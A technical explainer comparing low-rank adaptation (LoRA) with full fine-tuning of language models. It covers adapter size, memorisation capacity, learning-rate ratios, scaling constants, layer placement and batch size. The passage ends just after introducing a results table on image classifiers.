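# What adapters cost in learning: low-rank updates compared with full fine-tuning

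## Adapters, full fine-tuning and the three costs to measure

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, its initial general training on very large amounts of text. Developers use it to teach a model a new domain, an answer format, or a skill such as writing code. In full fine-tuning, every number inside the model can change. Developers can instead leave those numbers unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The most common adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes as the de facto standard for fine-tuning with few trained parameters.

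An adapter is small, and a developer can store, inspect and remove it without changing the rest of the model. It may also learn less than full fine-tuning would from the same data. How much less depends on the kind of training, the amount of data and the settings. Published estimates differ, partly because researchers have used the same words for different measurements.

### What each method changes

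A language model turns each token (usually a word or part of one) into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, the weights, that convert an input list into an output list. Llama-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights that is used in much of the research on this subject, has 32 layers with seven such matrices in each. Four belong to the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text. The other three are larger and belong to the feed-forward part (often abbreviated MLP), which processes each position on its own.

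Full fine-tuning runs the model on training examples, computes a small change to every weight that would reduce the error, and applies those changes, repeating this over many steps. Each weight matrix W becomes W'. The difference, ΔW = W' − W, has as many entries as W, so the update to the whole model is as large as the model.

LoRA restricts the form that ΔW can take. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept W frozen and added the product of two thin matrices to it:

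W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the update. BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but training changes only A and B.

The rank r limits what the update can do. BA is a sum of r pieces, each of which takes the dot product of the input with one row of A and adds the corresponding column of B, scaled by the result, to the output. A rank-16 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix can therefore respond to at most 16 independent features of the input and shift the output in at most 16 independent directions. Full fine-tuning produces a dense update, which can use up to 4096 of each.

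At the start of training, A contains random values and B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. The two matrices cannot both start at zero, because the gradient for each is a product that includes the other. Both gradients would be zero, and neither matrix would ever change.

An adapter's parameter count depends on its rank and the shape of the weight matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it holds 4096 × 16 numbers in B and 16 × 4096 in A, which makes 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. The count rises in proportion to the rank. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) gives a size of 20 million parameters for a rank-8 adapter on all seven types of matrix in Llama-2-7B.

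| Rank | One 4096 × 4096 matrix | All linear layers of Llama-2-7B | Share of 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | about 20 million | 0.3% |
| 16 | 131,072 | about 40 million | 0.6% |
| 64 | 524,288 | about 160 million | 2.3% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | about 640 million | 9% |

An adapter's size depends on which matrices developers adapt as well as on its rank. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted the query and value projections in attention. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that this choice trains 524,288 parameters per unit of rank on Llama-2-7B, compared with about 2.5 million when every linear layer has an adapter. "LoRA at rank 16" can thus mean 8 million trained parameters or 40 million. According to Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, adapting all the matrices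 has since become best practice. Adapters at their largest setting, rank 256, are hardly small, with nearly a tenth as many trained parameters as the model has in total.

### Why keep an update separate

An adapter is stored in a separate file from the base model. Hu and colleagues reported a 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes. A developer can keep many adapters, each from a different dataset or date, and test them one at a time on the same base model. If an adapter is faulty, the developer can switch it off to return to the original model, then retrain only that adapter to replace it. Separate files also let one server run many customized versions of a model together, which *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, lists among the operational reasons for choosing LoRA.

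A developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the base weights by adding BA to W, since the two have the same shape. The merged model runs exactly like an ordinary dense model and is no slower. Subtracting BA restores W if someone has kept the adapter.

A developer who has kept the original weights can also reverse a dense update, and can compute ΔW by subtraction. But ΔW is as large as the model. Successive dense updates are also harder to separate. If a second round of full fine-tuning starts from weights that the first round changed, subtracting the first difference leaves the second applied to a base it was never trained with. Developers can avoid this with adapters by training each one on the same frozen base.

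### Three kinds of further training

Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning come from three settings, and results from one do not carry over automatically to another.

Continued pretraining repeats the original task, predicting the next token of raw text, on billions of tokens from a new domain. In separate experiments, Biderman and colleagues used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages.

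Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of prompts and good answers. The datasets in the same study contain 73 million tokens of programming questions and 103 million of mathematics, so one pass through either uses less than a hundredth as many tokens as the continued-pretraining run.

In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, an automatic check marks them right or wrong, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Thinking Machines, for instance, trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, sampled 32 answers to each, and scored every answer against the average for its problem.

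### Where the expectation of parity came from

The idea that a small update might be enough is older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers a model needs to learn a task. They took a short list of d trainable numbers and a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over all the weights of the model. Training adjusted only the short list:

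θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ_d for the short list and P for the projection. They then looked for the smallest d at which the model reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gave 85% accuracy, the bar was 76.5%. This smallest d is their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, had an intrinsic dimension of only 207 on a task with about 3,700 training examples, which was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, the value was 774. The smaller BERT-Base had values of 1,608 and 8,030. Intrinsic dimension was generally lower in larger models, and it also fell over the course of a single model's pretraining. Harder tasks consistently had higher values.

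These results support LoRA only indirectly. The 90% threshold leaves out the last tenth of the score, and most disputes about adapters concern differences of that size or smaller. A low intrinsic dimension is also not the same as a low rank. A random projection of 207 numbers changes every weight, and the change to any one matrix will generally have full rank. Hu and colleagues said the earlier work had inspired them, but they proposed the low rank of the update as their own hypothesis.

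Their tests supported this on the tasks they chose. On GPT-3, an adapter with 37.7 million parameters scored 74.0% at translating questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and scores on this task typically fluctuated by half a point. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, the adapter scored 91.6% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. The adapter was also slightly better at summarizing conversations. For RoBERTa-Base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, LoRA averaged 87.2 and full fine-tuning 86.4, although the full fine-tuning figure came from earlier publications and not from a matched run. Rank made little difference. With adapters on the query and value matrices, the score on the database task was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

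Biderman and colleagues point out that the tasks showing this parity are easy for current models, and that classifying sentence pairs in particular is trivial for a model with billions of weights. Rank 1 also does as well as rank 64 on these tasks, so they cannot show when a rank is too low. Hu and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task. Their example was a task in a language other than that of pretraining, where retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

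### Final quality, data and compute

Most of the 2021 comparisons use final scores. Compared with full fine-tuning, an adapter can reach a lower final quality, need more data or training steps to reach a given quality, or use more compute and money for those steps. A study can find one of these disadvantages without finding the others.

Final quality is the score a method reaches when further training no longer helps. To measure it, researchers have to train both methods long enough and tune both properly, and many comparisons do only part of this. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 72 comparisons matched on model, dataset and batch size. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower error on held-out text in all 72, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Each run made only one pass through the data, so the missing 2% could be a lasting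 deficit or a delay that a second pass would make up.

The choice of learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can by itself create a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying the safety of prompts. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points. The study also varied the rate for one of its two models. LoRA scored 3.4 points higher at its best rate than at the preset one, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points higher. The difference between these gains is larger than the original lead, so for this model LoRA trails at the preset rates but not when each method uses its best rate.

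The second cost, measured in data or training steps, is called sample efficiency. The mathematics experiment of Biderman and colleagues shows it almost in isolation. After instruction tuning, full fine-tuning solved 64.1% of a set of school mathematics problems after two passes through the data, while LoRA at rank 256 peaked at 63.4% after eight passes. Their best scores were nearly equal, but LoRA was more than three points behind after two passes. The continued-pretraining runs showed both costs, as LoRA learned more slowly and still trailed full fine-tuning at 20 billion tokens.

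Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic operations of full fine-tuning for each pass. If LoRA learns as much per step, which Thinking Machines found on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, it uses nearly a third less compute. If it needs four times as many passes, as in the mathematics example, it uses at least 2.7 times as much. Fewer operations do not guarantee a shorter run, however. With standard software and a fixed batch size, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning. The financial cost also depends on the hardware, and a longer LoRA run may be less expensive for a developer whose GPUs do not have enough memory for full fine-tuning.

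## How much an adapter can store

One reason LoRA might trail full fine-tuning is that the adapter is too small for the information in the training data. Thinking Machines framed this as a calculation for supervised learning, which includes both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. The adapter's capacity is the number of trained parameters multiplied by the number of bits each can store. Developers can estimate the number of bits in the training data from the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If the data contain more bits than the adapter can hold, LoRA should fall behind.

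### Bits per parameter

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A random two-digit code has 100 possibilities, so it contains 6.6 bits.

Thinking Machines assumes a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, a figure from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li invented biographies of fictional people, drawing birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes at random from fixed lists. Because they knew the lists, they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model needs to store to reproduce the facts with a given accuracy. They trained models from scratch on the biographies and divided the stored bits by the number of parameters. Models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store about 14 billion bits.

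Reaching this figure required training on each fact about 1,000 times. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored only about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were irrelevant text, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through its data, so an adapter may store well under 2 bits per parameter.

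Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead of facts. If a model gives a sequence the probability p, a compression program can use the model to encode that sequence in log₂(1/p) bits. Random sequences have no patterns to exploit, so a model can shorten the code only by having stored something about the sequence itself:

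memorized bits = bits in the random sequence − log₂(1/p)

By this measure, small models trained from scratch stored 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two lines of work into a range of 2 to 4 bits. However, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a figure below that range, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for a family of small models that had to memorize random labels.

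### Measurements on adapters

These figures all come from models in which every weight was trainable. An adapter acts through a frozen network, which could make its parameters less useful. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-sequence method to adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, or 704 bits. They trained adapters on larger and larger collections of sequences and took the most bits an adapter memorized as its capacity.

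The number of bits a LoRA adapter stores per parameter varies with its rank and placement, even on a single model. On a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter after 256,000 training steps. A rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices stored 3.40, and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. With about 37,000 parameters in each case, an adapter on the feed-forward matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one on the attention matrices stored 2.03.

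Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. Tan and colleagues did not test larger models. Given these results, 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable, slightly cautious estimate for a thoroughly trained adapter that covers every layer. Shorter training again meant less storage. On the small model, adapters had stored 14% to 34% less after 16,000 steps than at the end of training.

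Pretraining did not increase the amount of random data the adapters could store. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapters to an untrained network with random weights. Once they let training adjust the overall scale of the network's output, the adapters stored slightly more than they did on the pretrained model. One possible reason is that a pretrained model makes confident predictions that are wrong for random text, and an adapter has to cancel these before it can store anything.

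### The information in a dataset

The other half of the calculation uses the loss, which for each token is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a token with a probability near 1 has a loss near zero. Training software usually reports the loss in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

The total loss over the first pass through a dataset, measured in bits, is the dataset's description length. Suppose one person wants to send the dataset to another who has the same base model, using as few bits as possible. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the model, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that batch. Both people then train their copies on the batch in exactly the same way, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved model. After one pass, the receiver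 has the whole dataset, and the total number of bits sent is the summed loss. Later passes do not count because the model has already trained on the text.

Thinking Machines puts the typical loss at around 1 bit per token, depending on the dataset and the model. At that rate, a dataset of 73 million tokens has a description length of about 73 megabits, which is an upper bound on the storage a model needs to memorize it word for word. Thinking Machines notes that doing well on new text of the same kind may take much less.

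### The sums for Llama-2-7B

The table shows the calculation for the two programming datasets of Biderman and colleagues, which contain 73 million tokens of code instructions and 20 billion tokens of raw Python code. The calculation assumes 2 bits per parameter and 1 bit per token.

| Trained parameters | Capacity | Compared with 73 megabits of code instructions | Compared with 20 gigabits of raw code |
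|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16, about 40 million | 80 megabits | 1.1 times | 0.4% |
| Rank 64, about 160 million | 320 megabits | 4.4 times | 1.6% |
| Rank 256, about 640 million | 1.3 gigabits | 18 times | 6.4% |
| All weights, 7 billion | 14 gigabits | 190 times | 70% |

On the raw code, the calculation predicts a gap at every rank, because even the largest adapter can store only about a sixteenth of the data. Biderman and colleagues found a gap at every rank, and lower ranks did worse.

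The calculation also roughly fits their mathematics instruction set, which has 103 million tokens. Rank 16 is slightly too small to store 103 megabits, and rank 64 could store three times that amount. In the experiment, rank 64 came within two percentage points of full fine-tuning, while rank 16 stayed about six points behind. This agreement is fragile, though, because at the 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for rank 16, the smaller adapter would hold 136 megabits and should have kept up. The dataset also consists of reworded versions of a smaller set of problems, so its true description length is probably below 103 megabits.

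The prediction fails on the code instructions. Rank 16 has just enough room and rank 64 has more than four times what it needs, but both scored below full fine-tuning. After four passes, rank 64 solved 41.7% of the test problems and full fine-tuning solved 47.0%. Higher ranks already scored better after a single pass. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, so rank clearly mattered on this dataset, although the calculation doesn't explain why.

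The argument could still hold if each parameter stored fewer bits. If the task required all 73 megabits, rank 64 would be too small at less than 0.46 bits per parameter, and rank 256 would be large enough at 0.11 or more. Values in this range are conceivable after only a few passes, given how far storage fell in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but choosing one after seeing the scores would not be a prediction.

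### Capacity that training leaves unused

Tests with facts instead of random tokens support the idea that ordinary training leaves much of an adapter's capacity unused. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B new facts with a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward matrices. In ten passes, the adapter learned all the facts in a set of 500 and 98% of those in a set of 3,000. The dimensions of the matrices imply that it had about 1.8 million parameters. At 2 bits each, these could store about 1,200 bits per fact in the larger set, far more than the name of a person or place needs.

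When Pletenev and colleagues mixed in ten facts the model already knew for each new one, the adapter learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts in the same number of passes. They attribute the drop to slower training. A lack of room is an unlikely cause on these numbers, since facts the base model already knew should have taken up little space in the adapter.

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), Back, Lee and colleagues looked for the point at which an adapter becomes full. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1024 on two 8-billion-parameter models, using invented phone books and statements that contradict what the models had learned, such as that Paris is in Italy. At each rank, recall fell once the dataset grew past a certain size. That size was larger at higher ranks, so rank sets a practical limit on how much an adapter can store.

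That limit was much lower than 2 bits per parameter would suggest. In one test, a single large adapter could not reliably recall a phone book of 64,000 tokens. A token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the phone book contained at most 1.1 megabits. Even a rank-2 adapter on only the query and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 850,000 parameters, which at 2 bits each gives a nominal capacity of 1.7 megabits. Back and colleagues then divided the phone book among several small adapters with the same total parameter count. These stayed accurate as long as the right adapter was active for each question. The single adapter therefore had enough parameters to store the phone book, but training did not use them effectively.

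Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, showed the same thing by changing the training objective. A rank-64 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B recalled 59% of the entries in a phone book exactly when trained with the standard objective, and all of them when trained with one that concentrates on tokens the model has not yet learned.

The two methods of measurement also give different results for which ranks store the most per parameter. Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose with rank, while Back and colleagues found that the amount of text recalled per parameter peaked at low ranks and then declined. Back and colleagues counted only data that an adapter could recall above a fixed accuracy, while Tan and colleagues also counted sequences that it had stored only in part. The training differed too. Back and colleagues used a fixed training setup, and Tan and colleagues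 compared ranks on a very small model after up to 256,000 steps. A large adapter may need more training than a small one before its extra parameters help.

### Why the description length overstates the need

The last row of the table shows that even the full model is too small to store all the code. At 2 bits per parameter, the weights of Llama-2-7B hold 14 gigabits, while the raw code takes up 20 gigabits. Those weights also have to retain everything from pretraining. Full fine-tuning nevertheless kept improving up to 20 billion tokens, so a model evidently does not have to store its training data to learn from it.

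The same point applies to pretraining on a larger scale. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 gigabits, but at 1 bit per token, its training data would have a description length of 15,000 gigabits, about 500 times as much. By this calculation the model should be far over capacity, yet developers normally train language models this way.

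Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of real text. The models memorized the text's details until the dataset exceeded their capacity. They then stored less about individual passages and began to learn patterns that also helped on new text. A rule of grammar or a common programming idiom takes few bits to store and lowers the loss on many tokens, so it is a better use of limited space than the exact wording of one document.

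The calculation therefore has two errors that work in opposite directions. Description length overstates what an adapter has to learn, and 2 bits per parameter can overstate what it stores in a short run. The errors partly cancel, which may be why the rule works when the difference is very large, as with 1.3 gigabits against 20. The rule is unreliable when the two estimates differ by less than a factor of about ten. Thinking Machines lists as open questions how much capacity supervised learning needs and how that capacity relates to the number of trained parameters.

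### What happens when an adapter is full

If an adapter filled up like a disk, its loss would stop falling at a level that depended on its rank. Thinking Machines tested for this by training adapters of rank 1 to 512 for one pass on an instruction dataset and on part of a dataset of worked reasoning. For each rank, it tried a range of learning rates and took the lowest loss among them at each step.

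Full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters followed nearly the same curve, with the loss falling by a constant amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first and then fell behind it, and the higher the rank, the later this happened. They kept improving after that, but more slowly, and Thinking Machines saw no distinct floor in the loss. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, reports a similar ordering by rank in its test on writing up clinical notes, where ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples and rank 8 and above did not.

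Gradual slowing makes sense if a full adapter can still exchange specific details for more general patterns. The law that Xu and colleagues fitted to memorized text is also smooth:

ΔL = C · r^a · ℓ^(−b) + c

Here ΔL is the reduction in average loss, r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and C, a, b and c are constants that depend on the model and data. The reduction shrinks steadily as the text gets longer and never drops suddenly to zero. The law held for ordinary text, random tokens and mixtures of the two.

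Tan and colleagues saw something close to a collapse with random sequences. A rank-1 adapter on the 0.5-billion-parameter model stored 54% of the information in 3,200 sequences, but with 6,400 sequences, the measured amount after the same number of steps was zero. Their measure counts a sequence only once the model predicts it better than chance, so the adapter may have made progress that the measure missed. Random sequences also share no patterns, so an adapter that cannot fit them all has nothing general to learn instead.

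For real text, the absence of a floor means that an undersized adapter first requires more data and training steps, and only later limits final quality. The extra training can be very large. When the loss falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, an adapter that improves at half the rate needs 100 times as many steps for a gain that would otherwise take 10 times as many. Few developers have that much additional data, and a single pass through the data cannot show whether the slower curve eventually levels off. In the continued-pretraining runs of Biderman and colleagues, the rank-16 adapter's score on programming problems rose by only 0.3 percentage points between 8 and 20 billion tokens, which in practice is hard to tell from a floor.

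## Losses that come from training dynamics, not size

An adapter with more than enough capacity can still learn less than full fine-tuning. LoRA trains two low-rank matrices, A and B, and the weight matrix changes only through their product. A learning rate or batch size that works well for full fine-tuning may therefore work poorly for LoRA, and a comparison that reuses those settings can show a gap unrelated to capacity.

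### Training a product

For each weight matrix, training computes a gradient G, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In the simplest version of full fine-tuning, each step changes the matrix by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. LoRA applies the same rule to B and A separately. With s standing for the scaling factor α/r, their gradients are:

gradient for B = s · GAᵀ

gradient for A = s · BᵀG

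B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero too, and the first step changes only B. The effect on the model's weights is:

ΔW = −ηs² · GAᵀA

The factor AᵀA removes the part of the gradient outside the input directions spanned by A's r rows, which are random at the start. Among the remaining directions, the weights change faster along those that A amplifies.

The adapter's effective step size also changes during training, even if the nominal learning rate stays constant. Full fine-tuning has no such built-in schedule. While B is small, a change to A hardly affects the model. As B grows, the same change has a larger effect, so learning speeds up. In Thinking Machines' full supervised runs, B's largest singular value had overtaken A's by the end of training.

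LoRA's update is a product of two matrices, which also makes LoRA harder to analyze. Classic proofs about gradient descent assume a limit on how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. According to *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, LoRA does not satisfy this assumption, so its convergence is poorly understood.

### The learning rate

LoRA needs a learning rate about 10 times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu3, a general instruction dataset, with both methods and a range of rates. The best-fitting ratio was 9.8, and it did not depend on the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that passes between layers. Thinking Machines gives its current estimates in *SL hyperparams*, a page of its documentation. They amount to this rule:

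η = 5 × 10⁻⁵ × M × (2000/H)^p

Here H is the width, M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning, and p is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a width of 4096, the rule gives learning rates of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues used a different optimizer and found ratios of 10 on code instructions and 20 on mathematics instructions. Thinking Machines has preliminary evidence for a ratio of about 15 in runs of fewer than about 100 steps, because B is close to zero for a larger share of a short run.

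Starting B at zero explains part of the ratio. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. In a dense matrix of width 4096, each output depends on 4096 weights, and one step moves them all in directions whose effects add up. In an adapter's first step, each output changes only through r weights in B, and the factor 1/r averages their effects. The output moves much less, so the adapter needs a higher learning rate.

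This reasoning suggests that wider models should need a larger ratio, which the measurements do not show. Thinking Machines derived a ratio of H/(2α) from a similar argument. With α = 32, that would be 64 for a width of 4096 and 128 for a width of 8192. In *LoRA Training Dynamics* (2025), Goel argues that such derivations go wrong by assuming that A stays random. For a rank-1 adapter under plain gradient descent, each step changes the single row a of A roughly as follows:

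a → a + ηGᵀGa

Repeating this multiplication turns the vector a toward the input direction in which the gradient is strongest. In a run on Llama-3.2-1B, the alignment rose sharply within a few steps. Once the vector points that way, the adapter's step along the gradient no longer shrinks as the model gets wider. When Goel started A in that direction instead of at random, the best learning rate for a rank-1 adapter matched that of full fine-tuning. The runs lasted only 100 steps, and Goel notes that the analysis does not explain why the usual ratio between the two rates is 10.

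Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, removed the ratio in another way, by giving B the random values, starting A at zero and setting the scaling factor to 1. The first step then changes A, whose rows are as long as those of a dense matrix. In most of the models they tested, the best learning rate was close to that of full fine-tuning at every rank. The tenfold ratio therefore comes from the conventional LoRA setup, not from low-rank updates in general. The theory is still incomplete, because their analysis of the conventional setup implies a ratio that grows with the square root of the width, and Thinking Machines found no growth.

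Developers can easily set the wrong learning rate. Thinking Machines warns in its *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of its training service, that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. The company has also changed its own advice. An earlier version of the guide put LoRA's rate at 20 to 100 times the full fine-tuning rate, depending on model size.

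LoRA can lose accuracy even when the ratio between its learning rate and that of full fine-tuning is right, as the prompt-safety experiment in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows. The preset rates were 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, a factor of 10 apart. The experiment tested six rates for each method on a 400-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads text but does not generate it. Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rates, with peak accuracies of about 87%. At the preset rates, which were therefore four times too high, only LoRA lost much accuracy. At five times the preset rates, full fine-tuning scored 83.2% and LoRA scored 68.0%.

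The researchers repeated the comparison at the selected rates, with 15 runs per method. Full fine-tuning had led by 2.1 points at the preset rates, but LoRA now led by 0.4. That lead was within the 2-point margin the researchers had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. The standard deviation between LoRA runs fell from 2.0 points to 0.65.

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA was similarly sensitive to the learning rate in instruction tuning. Its scores rose with the learning rate until training diverged, and no other rate they tried reached 90% of the best score. With full fine-tuning, two other rates reached that level on code and three did on mathematics. A coarse search over learning rates is therefore more likely to miss LoRA's best result than full fine-tuning's.

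### The scaling constant

LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, so the constant α affects how fast an adapter learns. Published recommendations for α differ widely at high rank. Thinking Machines used α = 32 at every rank, while Biderman and colleagues recommend α = 2r, which AWS also describes as typical in its documentation. The two choices give the same multiplier at rank 16, but at rank 256 the multiplier from α = 2r is 16 times larger.

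| Rank | α/r when α = 32 | α/r when α = 2r |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 2 |

The argument for a fixed α is that adapters of every rank should then start learning at the same speed. BA is the sum of r pieces whose starting values come from the same random distribution, so with Adam the first step changes each piece by the same amount on average. Dividing the sum by r turns it into an average, and the expected value of the average change doesn't depend on r. In the experiments, the early learning curves were so close that Thinking Machines worried that a bug was making the software ignore the rank. The curves separated later, but the best learning rate still varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

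Biderman and colleagues based their recommendation on final scores. They trained a rank-256 adapter on code instructions with several combinations of α and learning rate, and α = 512 (2r) beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate they tried. They found that using a higher learning rate to compensate for a small α made training unstable and often gave worse results. In continued pretraining on mathematics, α = 2r was also the better of two values.

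Thinking Machines' analysis of the settings helps to reconcile the two recommendations. With Adam, the scaling, the learning rates and the starting size of A affect training only through two combinations:

initial speed = α × starting size of A × learning rate for B

timescale of A = starting size of A ÷ learning rate for A

The timescale is roughly the number of steps A needs to move far from its random start. Raising α from 32 to 512 at rank 256 makes the adapter change 16 times as fast at first. Dividing the learning rate by 16 cancels this speedup, but A normally shares that rate with B, so A then needs 16 times as many steps to change substantially. The two recommendations therefore lead to different training even when the initial speeds match.

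These settings conflict less than they appear to, since each can work with a learning rate chosen for it. Chen and colleagues found that 1/r scaling keeps the best rate nearly constant across ranks but leaves a narrow margin before training diverges, which fits the instability that Biderman and colleagues saw. With a constant scaling factor, as under α = 2r, the theory from Chen and colleagues predicts that the best rate halves each time the rank quadruples, and their experiments broadly agreed. Biderman and colleagues had halved their rate between ranks 64 and 256 to avoid instability. It is unresolved whether a slower-moving A is better in itself. Thinking Machines could not improve on α = 32, but it used newer models and a different optimizer, and it measured loss instead of test scores.

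Mixing the recommendations is a more serious mistake. If a rank-256 adapter uses α = 32 with a learning rate chosen for α = 512, it starts learning at a sixteenth of the intended speed, which may make the extra rank appear useless. Biderman and colleagues point out that earlier work that found no effect of rank had kept α fixed as rank increased.

### Which layers have adapters

Adapters on attention alone do worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even with about the same number of trained parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a rank-256 adapter on attention (250 million parameters) with a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices (240 million). The attention adapter had a clearly higher loss. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones didn't help.

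The result also held for a small set of reasoning examples and for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which sends each token through only 8 of its many parallel feed-forward blocks. Thinking Machines varied the learning rate for each placement, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to be the cause. Biderman and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama-2-7B at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and most of the gain from adapting every matrix came from the feed-forward ones.

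Capacity may explain part of the difference, since Tan and colleagues measured about 50% more storage per parameter in feed-forward adapters. But attention-only adapters also learned more slowly on datasets too small to fill them. Thinking Machines suggests an explanation. The effect of a training step on one example on the prediction for another depends on how closely their gradients align, as measured by their dot product. This is a sum over all the trained weights, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute most. Adapters on every layer approximately reproduce the sum, so their early steps resemble full fine-tuning, while attention-only adapters omit the largest part of it.

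Many researchers followed the 2021 experiments in applying adapters only to the attention layers. A gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning measured with such adapters is not evidence about LoRA in its current form.

### Batch size

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples, using different batch sizes (the number of examples the model processes before each update). With 32 examples per batch, LoRA was slightly behind but caught up over time. With larger batches, the gap persisted and grew with batch size. The gap was about the same at every rank, so a bigger adapter would not have helped.

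Thinking Machines attributes LoRA's penalty at large batch sizes to the product of matrices but has not shown how it arises. One possible cause is that larger batches mean fewer updates. A pass through 10,000 examples takes about 310 updates at a batch size of 32 and about 40 at 256. LoRA uses its first updates to grow B from zero and turn A toward useful directions, and these take up a larger share of a short run. Fewer updates also have to be larger to cover the same distance. When A and B both change, the change in their product includes the two changes multiplied together, a term that may not point along the gradient. This term is negligible for small steps but not for large ones.

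Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so a developer who can use small batches loses little. The penalty matters more to developers who want large batches to spread a run over many GPUs.

### Adapters as large as the matrices they adapt

Both capacity and training dynamics limit a small adapter, so their effects are hard to separate at ordinary ranks. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, separated them by raising the rank until the adapter could represent any change that full training could make. The main experiments used small image classifiers, each trained on 5,000 images, 20% of them deliberately mislabeled. Ma placed adapters on the query, key and value projections of the last six layers and compared them with dense training of the same matrices, using the same data, label errors and random seeds.

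DeiT-Tiny, the main test model, has a width of 192. The adapter matches the dense matrices in parameter count at rank 144 and can represent every possible update at rank 192. The table gives the loss, in nats, on correctly labelled test images for runs that all used the same learning rate.

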